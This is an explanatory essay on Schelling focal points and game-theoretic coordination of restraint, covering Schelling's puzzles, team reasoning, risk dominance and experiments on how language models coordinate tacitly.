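# Schelling Points as a Way to Coordinate Caution

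## Focal points and the problems they solve

A focal point, or Schelling point, is a choice that people converge on without agreement because each expects the others to expect it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in a 1957 article and developed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and war. The idea matters for caution because states, companies and scientists often want to hold back from the same danger but have no authority to enforce their promises, so they need a stopping place they will all recognise.

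Schelling's evidence came from a questionnaire of short puzzles. In the best known, two people must meet in New York City on a given day. They haven't agreed on a place or time, they cannot communicate, and each knows that the other faces the same problem. Other puzzles offer a prize to people who name the same side of a coin or tick the same square in a grid. In another, two players each split $100 into piles A and B and win if their splits match. In a similar puzzle, each player writes down a claim to part of $100. If the claims total more than $100, both get nothing; otherwise, each gets what they claimed.

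| Puzzle | Commonest answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| One square in a four-by-four grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths |
| Where to meet in New York | Grand Central Station | More than half (no exact count) |
| When to meet there | Noon | Nearly all (no exact count) |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
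| Claim a share of $100 | $50 | 36 of 40 |

Two people guessing at random would match half the time on the coin and one time in sixteen on the grid. If Schelling's respondents had paired off at random, about three-quarters of the pairs would have matched on the coin and at least a third on the grid.

The sample was small, and Schelling himself called it "unscientific". He was teaching at Yale, in New Haven, Connecticut, and many of his respondents were students there. In a 2005 interview, Steelman's *Thomas Schelling*, he said Grand Central was a common answer to the New York question because most New England colleges then took only men or only women, couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to that station. Students he asked later "almost never" named it. The coin result has held up better. *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol 2009) cites a 1994 experiment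 by Judith Mehta and colleagues with 178 subjects, in which 87 percent chose heads.

The coin is also cleaner evidence than the money, because hardly anyone prefers heads for its own sake. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) point out in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* that people may pick an equal split because they like equality, whether or not it helps them to coordinate.

An option's salience, or how much it stands out, depends partly on whether it is the only one of its kind. Schelling gave some respondents a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to find a partner who had the same map. Eleven chose the house and would all have met, while four chose crossroads and each picked a different one.

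### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Game theorists call any situation a "game" if each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. They describe a game by listing the players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values the result of each combination of choices. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

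Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for predicting that people will play an equilibrium. If everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the forecast would fail because people believed it. When a game has exactly one equilibrium, that is the only forecast rational players can share.

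The argument doesn't determine what to choose in a coordination game, a situation with several stable outcomes in which each party wants its choice to fit the others' choices. In the game of claiming shares of $100 in whole dollars, if one player is going to claim $63, the other can do no better than claim $37, and the same holds for every pair of claims that adds up to $100. All 101 such pairs are equilibria, yet 36 out of 40 people wrote down the same number.

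John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to close this gap in 1988 with a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. In heads or tails, the two matching outcomes have identical payoffs, so such a rule has no basis for choosing between them. Schelling had already objected more generally, as Myerson recounts, that any theorist's rule would be self-enforcing once everybody accepted it. On that view, a successful selection rule would itself be a kind of focal point.

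One of Schelling's puzzles shows that payoffs alone do not determine the focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 in tax between them, and each writes down a share without consulting the other. If the shares total less than $25, each has to pay the full $25. The payoffs are the same as in the $100 puzzle but with a smaller sum, since the players are in effect dividing a $25 refund. But five of the six people with the higher income, and seven of the ten with the lower, wrote shares in proportion to the incomes, $15 and $10. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits, which also had no effect on the payoffs, most people went back to an equal split.

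### Common knowledge

Schelling illustrates the difficulty with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband should go where his wife will go, but she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to expect him, and so on. The information desk works as a meeting place only if it is obvious to both of them and both can count on that.

They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone know the thing. Suppose each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now each knows that the others know.

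Publicly announcing something everyone already knows can change what people do, as an old puzzle shows. Two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so each already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this fact and says that a bell will ring repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons, "If my face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce, concluded that the messy face was their own, and wiped it." At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's failure to move at the first ring.

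Most people never have an endless chain of such knowledge, and philosophers and economists have worked out weaker, approximate versions. In practice, the parties must be able to see a focal point together, or at least rely on one another to have seen it.

### Four games

The payoffs determine what a focal point can do. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

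Heads or tails is a game of pure coordination:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and neither player cares which one they reach. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a coin and they match half the time. A focal point can solve this problem by itself, because neither player has a reason to resist it, and a player who expects the other to follow it does strictly better by following it too.

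The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave the other and catch a hare alone. Myerson gives a version in which two people approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way:

| | Friendly | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

There are again two equilibria, but one is better for everyone, which game theorists call payoff dominance. Players may still not reach it, because a friendly player gets 0 if the other is aggressive. With these numbers, friendliness has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of a friendly partner is above two in three. Myerson imagines two islands with the same resources, one where people expect friendliness and a poorer one where they expect aggression. Someone on the poorer island who acts friendly gets 0 instead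 of 20. A focal point can move a group out of the bad equilibrium if it shifts everyone's expectations together, but it can also keep the group there, because a bad habit that everyone expects is also focal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a real case involving drivers. In some cities, drivers race through yellow lights, and the cross traffic pauses before moving off on green. In others, drivers slow down on yellow, and the cross traffic starts at once. Slowing down lets more cars turn at each change of the lights and reduces jams, but racing through is the habit in more cities. A lone driver who brakes on yellow in a city where others race through gets hit from behind.

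In the battle of the sexes there is a conflict of interest: both players want to coordinate but rank the outcomes differently. Schelling produced one by changing the prizes for heads or tails, in dollars:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Without the labels, the two equilibria are symmetric, so players cannot choose between them by working out their best replies. When the options were labelled, 16 of the 22 people in the favoured role chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in the other role. The disadvantaged players were right to give way, because against those opponents heads paid $1.45 on average and tails 82 cents. If everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have won anything. A focal point can therefore help people coordinate even when they prefer different outcomes, though the effect was weaker here. About 70 percent chose heads,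 compared with 86 percent when the prizes were equal. The groups were small, so the difference could be partly luck.

The prisoner's dilemma looks much like the stag hunt:

| | Friendly | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Aggressive** | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

Against a friendly player, aggression now yields 50 and friendliness yields 30. Against an aggressive player, aggression yields 20 and friendliness yields nothing. Aggression is better either way, so mutual aggression is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual friendliness. A focal point works by changing what people expect of one another. The rational choice depends on those expectations in the stag hunt, as Skyrms (2004) says in *The Stag Hunt*, but not in a dilemma that the players face only once. In that dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will be friendly still does better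 by being aggressive.

Some commentators interpret the battle of Delium, fought in 424 BC, as a case where each soldier is better off running whatever the others do. If the line will hold without him, he risks his life for nothing by staying, and if it will break, staying is even more dangerous. When all the soldiers reason this way, the army dissolves. Pointing out an obvious line to defend would not change a soldier's incentives, but armies did change them by executing deserters.

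Repetition is the other way out of the dilemma, but repeating it a known number of times is not enough. If two people play it exactly twice, each would like to promise, "I will be friendly tomorrow if you are friendly today", but the promise is worthless because aggression is the better choice in the last round. If tomorrow's game is instead Myerson's stag hunt, the players can settle on its good equilibrium if both were friendly today and on its bad one if either was not. Both the promise and the threat are then believable, because both outcomes are equilibria of tomorrow's game. A player who is aggressive today gains 20 (50 instead of 30) but loses 30 tomorrow (20 instead of 50), so the arrangement holds as long as the players value tomorrow at more than two-thirds of today. With the same patience, it also holds if they repeat the dilemma with no fixed end.

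Mutual aggression in every round also remains an equilibrium. A focal point cannot help with a one-shot dilemma, but repetition creates more than one equilibrium to select from. Repetition also brings back conflict. An online essay, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, notes that a repeated dilemma has many good equilibria which favour different players, and that players who insist on incompatible ones can end up punishing each other forever.

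It therefore matters which table describes a real situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore complain that writers use the dilemma too readily. They argue that if cooperation is not an equilibrium, the "problem" of achieving it has no solution. The stag hunt is then the better model wherever cooperation is difficult but possible.

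### Three meanings of caution

People call a choice cautious for at least three reasons. One is risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, such as taking $50 rather than tossing a coin for $100 or nothing. A person can be risk averse even when no one else is involved.

The individually safe choice is the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad for the chooser, however unlikely that outcome is. In both of Myerson's tables, this choice is aggression, which always yields at least 20, while friendliness can yield 0. Choosing this way makes sense against an opponent who gains exactly what the chooser loses. In a stag hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the other player may be happy to see the chooser do well, so guarding against the worst outcome is harder to justify.

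Finally, shared restraint means that all parties hold back from something that could harm them all, so no party can achieve it alone.

A rumour of a petrol shortage shows how the individually safe choice, shared restraint and risk aversion differ. A driver on her way to work has enough fuel to last until Friday, and the town's only station has plenty for everyone if people fill up on their usual days. The individually safe choice is to join the queue now, because at worst she will be late for work, whereas waiting could leave her without a car for a week. Shared restraint means that everyone drives past the station. Risk aversion can lead her to do either. If she has watched her neighbours ignore several such rumours, waiting looks almost certain to do her no harm, and the queue, which could take ten minutes or an hour and a half, looks like the gamble. If she expects them to panic, risk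 aversion leads her to join the queue, and if the town's other drivers think the same way, they will empty the station by evening.

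## How people arrive at the same choice without talking

Schelling's respondents often matched even though, unlike the driver deciding whether to queue for petrol, they couldn't watch what others did. There are two competing theories of how they did this. According to one, each person guesses what the other would pick and picks the same thing. According to the other, each person works out which rule would serve them both and follows it.

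In one of Schelling's puzzles, people had to name any positive number, and the most common answer was 1. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put this question and others like it to two groups. People in one group could answer however they liked. Each person in the other group had to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner in the room.

### The coordination index

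The usual measure of success is the coordination index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. To work it out, take each answer in turn and multiply the number of people who gave it by that number less one. Add up the results, then divide by the size of the group times that size less one. (The "less one" is there because nobody can be their own partner.) In Schelling's coin question, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so the index is

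(36 × 35 + 6 × 5) ÷ (42 × 41) = 1,290 ÷ 1,722 ≈ 0.75

Random answers would give an index of 0.5 on the coin question but only 0.2 on a question with five options. To compare questions, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. A score of 1 on this normalised index means people did no better than chance, and the coin question scores about 1.5 out of a possible 2.

*Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) lists the most common answers to four of the questions that Mehta and colleagues asked. The index figures below include only those answers, so the true values are a little higher.

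| Question | Favourite when answering freely | Favourite when trying to match | Index, answering freely | Index, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Any colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) | 0.03 | 0.20 |

People did better on every question when they were trying to match. For flowers, this was mainly because more of them chose the answer that was already the most popular. For the other three questions, the most popular answer changed. The favourite year went from 1971, presumably the birth year of those who chose it and so no help in matching a stranger, to 1990, which was probably the current year. Fewer than 5 percent of the people answering freely wrote the number 1, but 40 percent of those trying to match a partner did.

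### Guessing what the other person would pick

The philosopher David Lewis, in his book *Convention* (1969), started from the idea that people tend to pick whatever stands out when they have no reason to prefer any of their options. If two people trying to make the same choice each know this about the other, each has a reason to pick what stands out. Knowing that the other has worked this out too gives each a further reason.

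Later economists turned this idea into levels of reasoning. In the number puzzle, a level-0 person writes whatever number comes to mind. A level-1 person assumes that the partner is at level 0 and writes the number that level-0 people are most likely to pick. A level-2 person assumes that the partner is at level 1, and so on. John Maynard Keynes had described something similar in 1936, when he compared investing to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. To win, a reader has to ignore her own taste and predict everyone else's, or predict what everyone else will predict.

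Cognitive hierarchy theory treats a population as a mixture of people who reason at different levels. Mehta and her co-authors distinguish an option's primary salience, or its pull on people who are merely picking, from its secondary salience, or its pull on people guessing what others will pick.

How much the higher levels add depends on what people at those levels know. In the version Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested in 2010, a level-2 person assumes that level-1 people have made the same guess about level 0 as she has, so she writes what she would have written at level 1. Everyone above her does the same. Bodoff (2020), in *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, contrasts this with a model by Vincent Crawford and colleagues, in which level-2 people know how level-1 people actually choose. If level-1 people in the number puzzle split between 1 and 7, with 1 slightly ahead, every level-2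 person in Crawford's model writes 1, but the split remains in Bardsley's.

The number results don't fit either version well. Level-1 people who correctly guessed what others would pick would write 7, because that was the most common answer when people chose freely. The theory can still explain why so many wrote 1 if they wrongly believed that 1 was the popular pick. Mehta and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't ask anyone to guess what other people would pick.

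The philosopher Margaret Gilbert raised a deeper objection in 1989, which Geurts explains. Even if 1 stands out to both players and this is common knowledge, that alone gives a perfectly rational player no reason to write it. Anna should write 1 only if she has reason to think that Ben will, and the same goes for Ben, so they face the same endless chain of expectations as the couple in the department store.

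Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict. Real people stop reasoning after a few steps, everybody knows this, and it is rational to take it into account. Levels of reasoning make the reply precise, because the chain of reasoning ends with a level-0 person who writes a number for no reason. Level-0 people don't need to exist, as long as others believe that some do. But if Anna and Ben each know that the other is too thoughtful to write the first number that comes to mind, Gilbert's objection still fully applies.

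### Asking what would serve both

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people use team reasoning in these puzzles. Anna asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what Ben will do?" She looks for the rule that would give the best result if they both followed it, and then does her part.

In the number puzzle, one possible rule is "write the first number that comes to mind". Fewer than one pair in twenty would match by following it, going by the free answers that Mehta and colleagues collected. Every pair that followed the rule "write the smallest number" would match. Nobody can follow "write the largest number", because there is no largest number. A team reasoner therefore writes 1 even if it is nobody's favourite number and she doesn't expect anybody to think it is.

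This avoids Gilbert's regress, since Anna settles on the rule without first predicting Ben's choice. She still needs some reason to think that Ben is reasoning as part of the same team. Anna and Ben may also think of different rules. In the group trying to match, 14 percent wrote 7, which many people consider lucky, and 13 percent wrote 10, which is a round number. People now have to coordinate on a rule instead of a number, but this is easier because they can think of only a handful of sensible rules, whereas there are infinitely many numbers.

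The theories make clearly different predictions when the option that stands out is slightly worse than the rest. Suppose two players choose among four options. Matching on any of the first three pays each player $10, matching on the fourth pays $9, and nothing else distinguishes them. A level-1 player who expects the other to pick at random chooses one of the $10 options because they pay more, and a level-2 player does the same. Two such players have a one-in-three chance of matching, so each gets $3.33 on average. Team reasoners notice that "take the $9 option" is the only rule that identifies a single option, so they both follow it and get $9 every time.

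### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden designed their 2010 experiments to tell the theories apart. Each participant saw a short list of options and had to either pick any option, guess what somebody else had picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner. If people coordinate by guessing what others would pick, the last two groups should give the same answers, but if they use team reasoning, the answers can differ.

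The economists ran one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, with different lists. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, give the average scores on the normalised index, where 1 is chance:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, guessers agreed with one another only slightly more than pickers did, while coordinators agreed far more than either group. Cognitive hierarchy can't easily explain the gap between guessers and coordinators, because in Bardsley's version a coordinator does what a guesser does. Aharon and colleagues sorted the answers by what made them stand out. Pickers and guessers in Amsterdam tended to choose extremes, such as the largest or smallest item. Coordinators more often chose the one item that lacked something the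 others shared, as people would if they were looking for a rule that singles out one option.

In Nottingham, guessers did almost as well as coordinators, and on several questions both groups had the same favourite. Given a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, a team reasoner would naturally choose Ontario, the only one in Canada. But Florida was the clear favourite among both guessers (2.77) and coordinators (2.88), while the pickers' answers were scattered (1.20). Another list offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as things to win. "Nothing" is the odd one out, but guessers and coordinators overwhelmingly chose money. They seem to have asked themselves what others would like.

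Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the way people reason depends on the setting. That seems right, though the Nottingham results are weaker evidence against team reasoning than the Amsterdam results are against cognitive hierarchy. A team could also adopt the rule "choose whatever most people would like", which works well when the likely favourite is as obvious as money. People in Amsterdam, where guessing helped so little, had more reason to look for another way to choose.

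Bodoff found a case harder to reconcile with team reasoning. Labels work very well when all the matches pay the same, as *Focal Points and Payoff Information* reports, and less reliably when the players want different matches. Bodoff asked what happens when everyone agrees which match is better but the label that stands out belongs to the worse one. For example, matching on "Blue" might pay both players 5, while matching on "Green" pays both 10. Earlier experiments suggest that blue is the more salient colour. Without any other cues, Bodoff's players chose the higher payoff in games of this kind and almost ignored the labels.

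In other games, players first saw something that the labels could refer to, such as a picture. They mostly chose the label they thought fitted it best, even when the other label paid more and was also the better choice for someone unsure what their partner would do. Payoffs seemed to matter only when the two labels fitted about equally well. A team that wanted the best result would have chosen the higher payoff in both versions. Groups trying to agree on a cautious limit can make the same mistake, choosing a limit because its label describes the situation well even though they would all prefer another.

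### Noticing the same distinctions

Both theories assume that the players see the same options, but Bacharach pointed out that they may not. People choose between options based on how they describe them, and they can describe them only by distinctions they have noticed. Someone who hasn't noticed that one square on a grid is a slightly different shade cannot decide to choose "the darker square". Bacharach called the distinctions that a person brings to a problem their "frame".

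Suppose two people each see the same ten cups, separately shuffled, and win if they choose the same cup. Two cups are blue and identical. The other eight are white, and one has a hairline crack. If both players ignore the crack and choose a blue cup, they match half the time. The cracked cup is unique, so it would be a perfect focal point if both players were sure to notice it.

Suppose that each player has a 90 percent chance of noticing the crack, that anyone who notices it chooses that cup, and that anyone who doesn't chooses a blue one. Both notice it 81 percent of the time and always match when they do. Both miss it 1 percent of the time and match in half of those cases. Overall, they match about 82 percent of the time. If each has only a 50 percent chance of noticing, they match about 38 percent of the time, which is worse than if nobody had looked for cracks. Looking for cracks helps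 only if each player's chance of noticing is above two-thirds. Similarly, a limit that only specialists can recognise may coordinate a group less well than a cruder one that everybody sees.

If both players notice the crack but each believes the other has missed it, both choose a blue cup and again match half the time. So the parties must share a frame and, unless they would have made the same choice anyway, know that they share it.

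A label that looks shared doesn't help players coordinate if it refers to something different for each of them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests AI systems on a game in which two players each see five levers numbered 1 to 5 and have to pull the same one. Each player has a private numbering, so one player's lever 1 may be the other's lever 4. After every round, each player learns which lever the other pulled, expressed in their own numbering. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, wrote a plan that begins with lever 1 as "a Schelling focal point". If both players follow the plan, they match in the first round one time in five, the same as if they chose at random.

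If the players fail to match, the plan is for each to switch to the other's lever if its number is higher than their own, and otherwise stay. The aim is for one player to move while the other stays. But a player on lever 1 who has failed to match always sees a higher number, so both players switch and end up swapping levers. Each then sees the other on lever 1, a lower number, so both stay and never match.

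### Language models as a test

Large language models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. That text describes Saturday nights and holidays in Florida, but the models have experienced neither, so researchers can use them to check how far salience carries over to a different kind of mind.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open questions like those of Mehta and colleagues, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When two copies of the same model tried to match answers, they succeeded 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for two people. Models also matched more often when they were trying to match than when they were just picking an answer, so they adjusted their answers to the task.

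But much of their advantage comes from being alike. When the aim was to give different answers, copies of a model still gave the same one 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Pairs of models that tended to agree when merely picking also agreed more when they were trying to match. Agreement fell when the researchers paired different models, gave the models the personal characteristics of human participants, or made the output more random. Copies that would give the same answer anyway don't need to know that they share a frame. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy, or that it faced "another person", changed what it wrote about its partner but hardly changed how often it matched.

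Aharon and colleagues used the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists to compare more than 20 models with people question by question. Their main analysis used seven models that anyone can download, all from 2024 and 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026. The models did well overall. On the Amsterdam list they performed about as well as people, even in the "coordinate" condition. On the Nottingham list, people clearly beat the seven models taken together. But within a single family of models, Meta's Llama models scored 2.50, above the 2.18 for people, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 2.14, just below it.

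The models failed mostly on lists where people relied on culture or everyday common sense. On the list with Florida, the models tended to choose whatever came first. When the researchers told them to choose the option most different from the rest, they nearly always chose Ontario. On the list of prizes, they favoured chocolate over money when trying to coordinate, and scored 2.71, compared with 4.33 for people. Another list contained the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, and many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. This rule singles out exactly one option, but it works only if the partner also thinks to check for primes.

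Aharon and colleagues varied how long two of OpenAI's models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, reasoned before answering, and found that longer reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled the order between runs. This fits Bacharach's point better than it fits the idea that coordination depends on reaching a higher level of reasoning. A player who thinks for longer finds more distinctions that the partner may not have noticed.

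*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a related result for identical model agents that act at the same time without communicating. When these agents tried to predict one another, their choices diverged in tasks where they needed to match. They did better with a method that had them reason from the situation they could all see.

Information about the partner's background helped most in Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham. On a list of times of the week, the models then chose Saturday night almost every time, as most people had when guessing or coordinating, and scored 4.74 out of 5. The same prompt did not help on the list with Florida. On the list of years, it led GPT-oss-120B, on its highest reasoning setting, to choose 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

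Models that match each other would not necessarily match people. Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's answers and comparing the score with that of people alone. In the "coordinate" condition, adding the model's answers lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, well over half of what people had scored above chance. When the model was told about its partner's background, the loss fell to 0.09 in Amsterdam but was still 0.49 in Nottingham.

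## The choice that is safe for one and the choice that is safe for all

When two people fail to match in Schelling's number puzzle, both win nothing, whichever numbers they wrote. In a stag hunt, a mismatch mainly hurts the player who was counting on the other, so she has to consider both which choice is obvious and how sure she is that the other player will make it.

Suppose that Anna and Ben own neighbouring coal mines under the same hill. Each can pause work to help build a shared ventilation shaft ("restrain") or carry on mining ("proceed"). Letters stand for the payoffs:

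| | Restrain | Proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | R, R | S, T |
| **Proceed** | T, S | P, P |

This is a stag hunt if each owner does best by matching the other's choice (R > T and P > S) and both would rather hold back together than proceed together (R > P).

Let p be the probability, in Anna's view, that Ben will restrain. If she restrains, she can expect pR + (1 − p)S on average. If she proceeds, she can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better bet when

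p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what she gains by restraining when Ben does too, and the right side is what she loses by restraining alone, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for p gives the confidence she needs:

p* = (P − S) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S))

Suppose each owner earns 9 if they build the shaft together, 5 by carrying on whatever the other does, and 1 by pausing alone. Anna could gain 4 or lose 4 by pausing, so p* is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. In Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players, p* was two-thirds.

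The required confidence can be much higher. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people gain if both accept, but the required confidence, p*, is 0.9. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger beforehand.

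Making restraint more rewarding lowers p*, and so does protecting anyone who restrains alone. If an insurer guaranteed 3 instead of 1 to an owner who paused alone, p* would fall from 0.5 to one-third. Making the shaft more valuable would have the same effect if its builders earned 13 each instead of 9.

### The better outcome and the better bet

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory compared equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. Payoff dominance favours restraint in any stag hunt because R is greater than P. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is the better bet for a party unsure what the others will do.

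To find the risk-dominant equilibrium in a two-player game, we multiply what each player would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. A player loses R − T by leaving joint restraint and P − S by leaving the equilibrium where both proceed. When the players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one that is best for a player if the other is equally likely to restrain or proceed. That choice is restraint if p* is below 0.5 and proceeding if p* is above 0.5.

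The individually safe choice can be the worse bet. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms gives an example where a hare is worth 3, a share of the stag is worth 4 and hunting the stag alone is worth nothing. A pessimist hunts hare. So does a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either, because stag is the better bet only if the probability that the other hunts stag is above 0.75. If the hare were worth only 1, that threshold would fall to 0.25. The pessimist would still hunt hare, but the uncertain hunter would hunt stag.

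Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. One argument for this ranking, a form of team reasoning, is that Anna and Ben know they would talk each other into building the shaft if they could meet, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without meeting. Van Damme and Carlsson object that the argument comes close to assuming that the players reason collectively, and they want a theory that starts from individual decisions. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk dominance the standard.

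### When everyone has to hold back

Suppose that restraint works only if every party restrains, and that p* is 0.6. Each party then has to be at least 60 percent sure that all the others will restrain. If there are n parties and the others choose independently, each restraining with probability q, then qⁿ⁻¹ must be at least 0.6.

| Number of parties | Trust needed in each of the others | Chance that all the others restrain, if each is 60% likely to |
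|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 1% |

Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together but a thousand people cannot. On these numbers, each of the thousand would need to be 99.95 percent sure that each of the others would help.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the parties choose independently. If the other nine parties all watch the same signal and respond to it in the same way, a tenth party needs only 60 percent confidence in what they will do, the same as if there were one other party. A focal point can therefore help a large group by correlating its members' choices, even if no member becomes more trustworthy.

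### How risk aversion cuts both ways

Economists usually represent risk aversion by supposing that each extra unit of payoff matters less than the one before. A simple way to do this is to take the square root of each payoff. Anna's possible earnings of 1, 5 and 9 then count as 1, 2.24 and 3. Rising from 5 to 9 adds only 0.76, while falling from 5 to 1 takes away 1.24, so she now needs to be 62 percent sure of Ben, up from 50 percent.

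The same thing happens in every stag hunt where the payoffs are certain and T is at least as large as P. A player's possible loss from restraining alone covers a lower range of payoffs than her possible gain from restraining together, so risk aversion gives the loss more weight. *Playing it Safe* (2023) gives more general conditions under which a risk-dominant choice stays risk dominant however much more risk averse the players become.

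The effect can reverse if proceeding is dangerous. Suppose that mining without the shaft could cause a gas explosion. If either owner carries on, there is an even chance that an explosion will wreck both mines and leave both owners with nothing. If there is no explosion, an owner who carries on earns 10, and one who pauses alone earns 2. The averages are still 5 and 1, so an owner who cares only about averages still needs to be 50 percent confident that the other will pause, but a risk-averse owner now needs less confidence than that.

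| | Without gas | Square-root value | With gas | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 9 | 3.00 | 9 | 3.00 |
| Proceed | 5 | 2.24 | 10 or 0 | 1.58 |
| Restrain alone | 1 | 1.00 | 2 or 0 | 0.71 |
| **p\*** | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Without gas, Anna's only risk is Ben's choice, and she can avoid it by continuing to mine. With gas, continuing no longer guarantees her 5, and she avoids a gamble only if both owners pause. She still needs some confidence that Ben will pause, because pausing alone doesn't prevent an explosion. If he continues, she faces the same danger whether or not she pauses, so she might as well earn more while the mine lasts.

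The danger has to be fairly large to have this effect. If the averages stay the same and the chance of an explosion is 10 percent, p* is still 0.57. p* falls back to 0.5 when the chance is about one in four. But real disasters usually lower the averages too. If an owner who carries on has an even chance of 5 or nothing, and an owner who pauses alone has an even chance of 1 or nothing, p* is only 0.24 even for someone with no risk aversion.

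Whether cautious people will hold back or proceed therefore depends on which choice carries the risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) reaches a similar result for populations whose members keep revising their choices and sometimes make mistakes. Sufficiently risk-averse populations settle on the equilibrium with the best worst case, and sufficiently risk-seeking ones settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff. When the same equilibrium is best on both counts, attitudes to risk may make no difference.

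Anna also has to consider how risk averse Ben is. If there is no gas and she knows that he hates risk, she should expect him to carry on mining. In an experiment by Buyukboyaci (2014), players' willingness to take the risky action depended on their opponent's attitude to risk but not on their own.

### How a small private doubt spreads

So far, Anna and Ben have known the payoffs exactly. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) examines what happens if each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. This is called a global game, because the players must consider a range of games they might be in. The paper proves that in games with two players and two choices, rational players must play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

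The example of the mines without gas shows why. We can scale the payoffs so that joint restraint is worth 1, restraining alone is worth 0 and proceeding is worth x, which makes p* equal to x. Each owner has a surveyor who estimates x with a small error, and neither owner sees the other's estimate.

If Anna's estimate is above 1, she proceeds whatever Ben does. If it is just below 1, Ben's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it, so his has a nearly even chance of being above 1, in which case he will proceed. Restraint is therefore worth about 1/2 to her, while proceeding is worth almost 1, so she proceeds.

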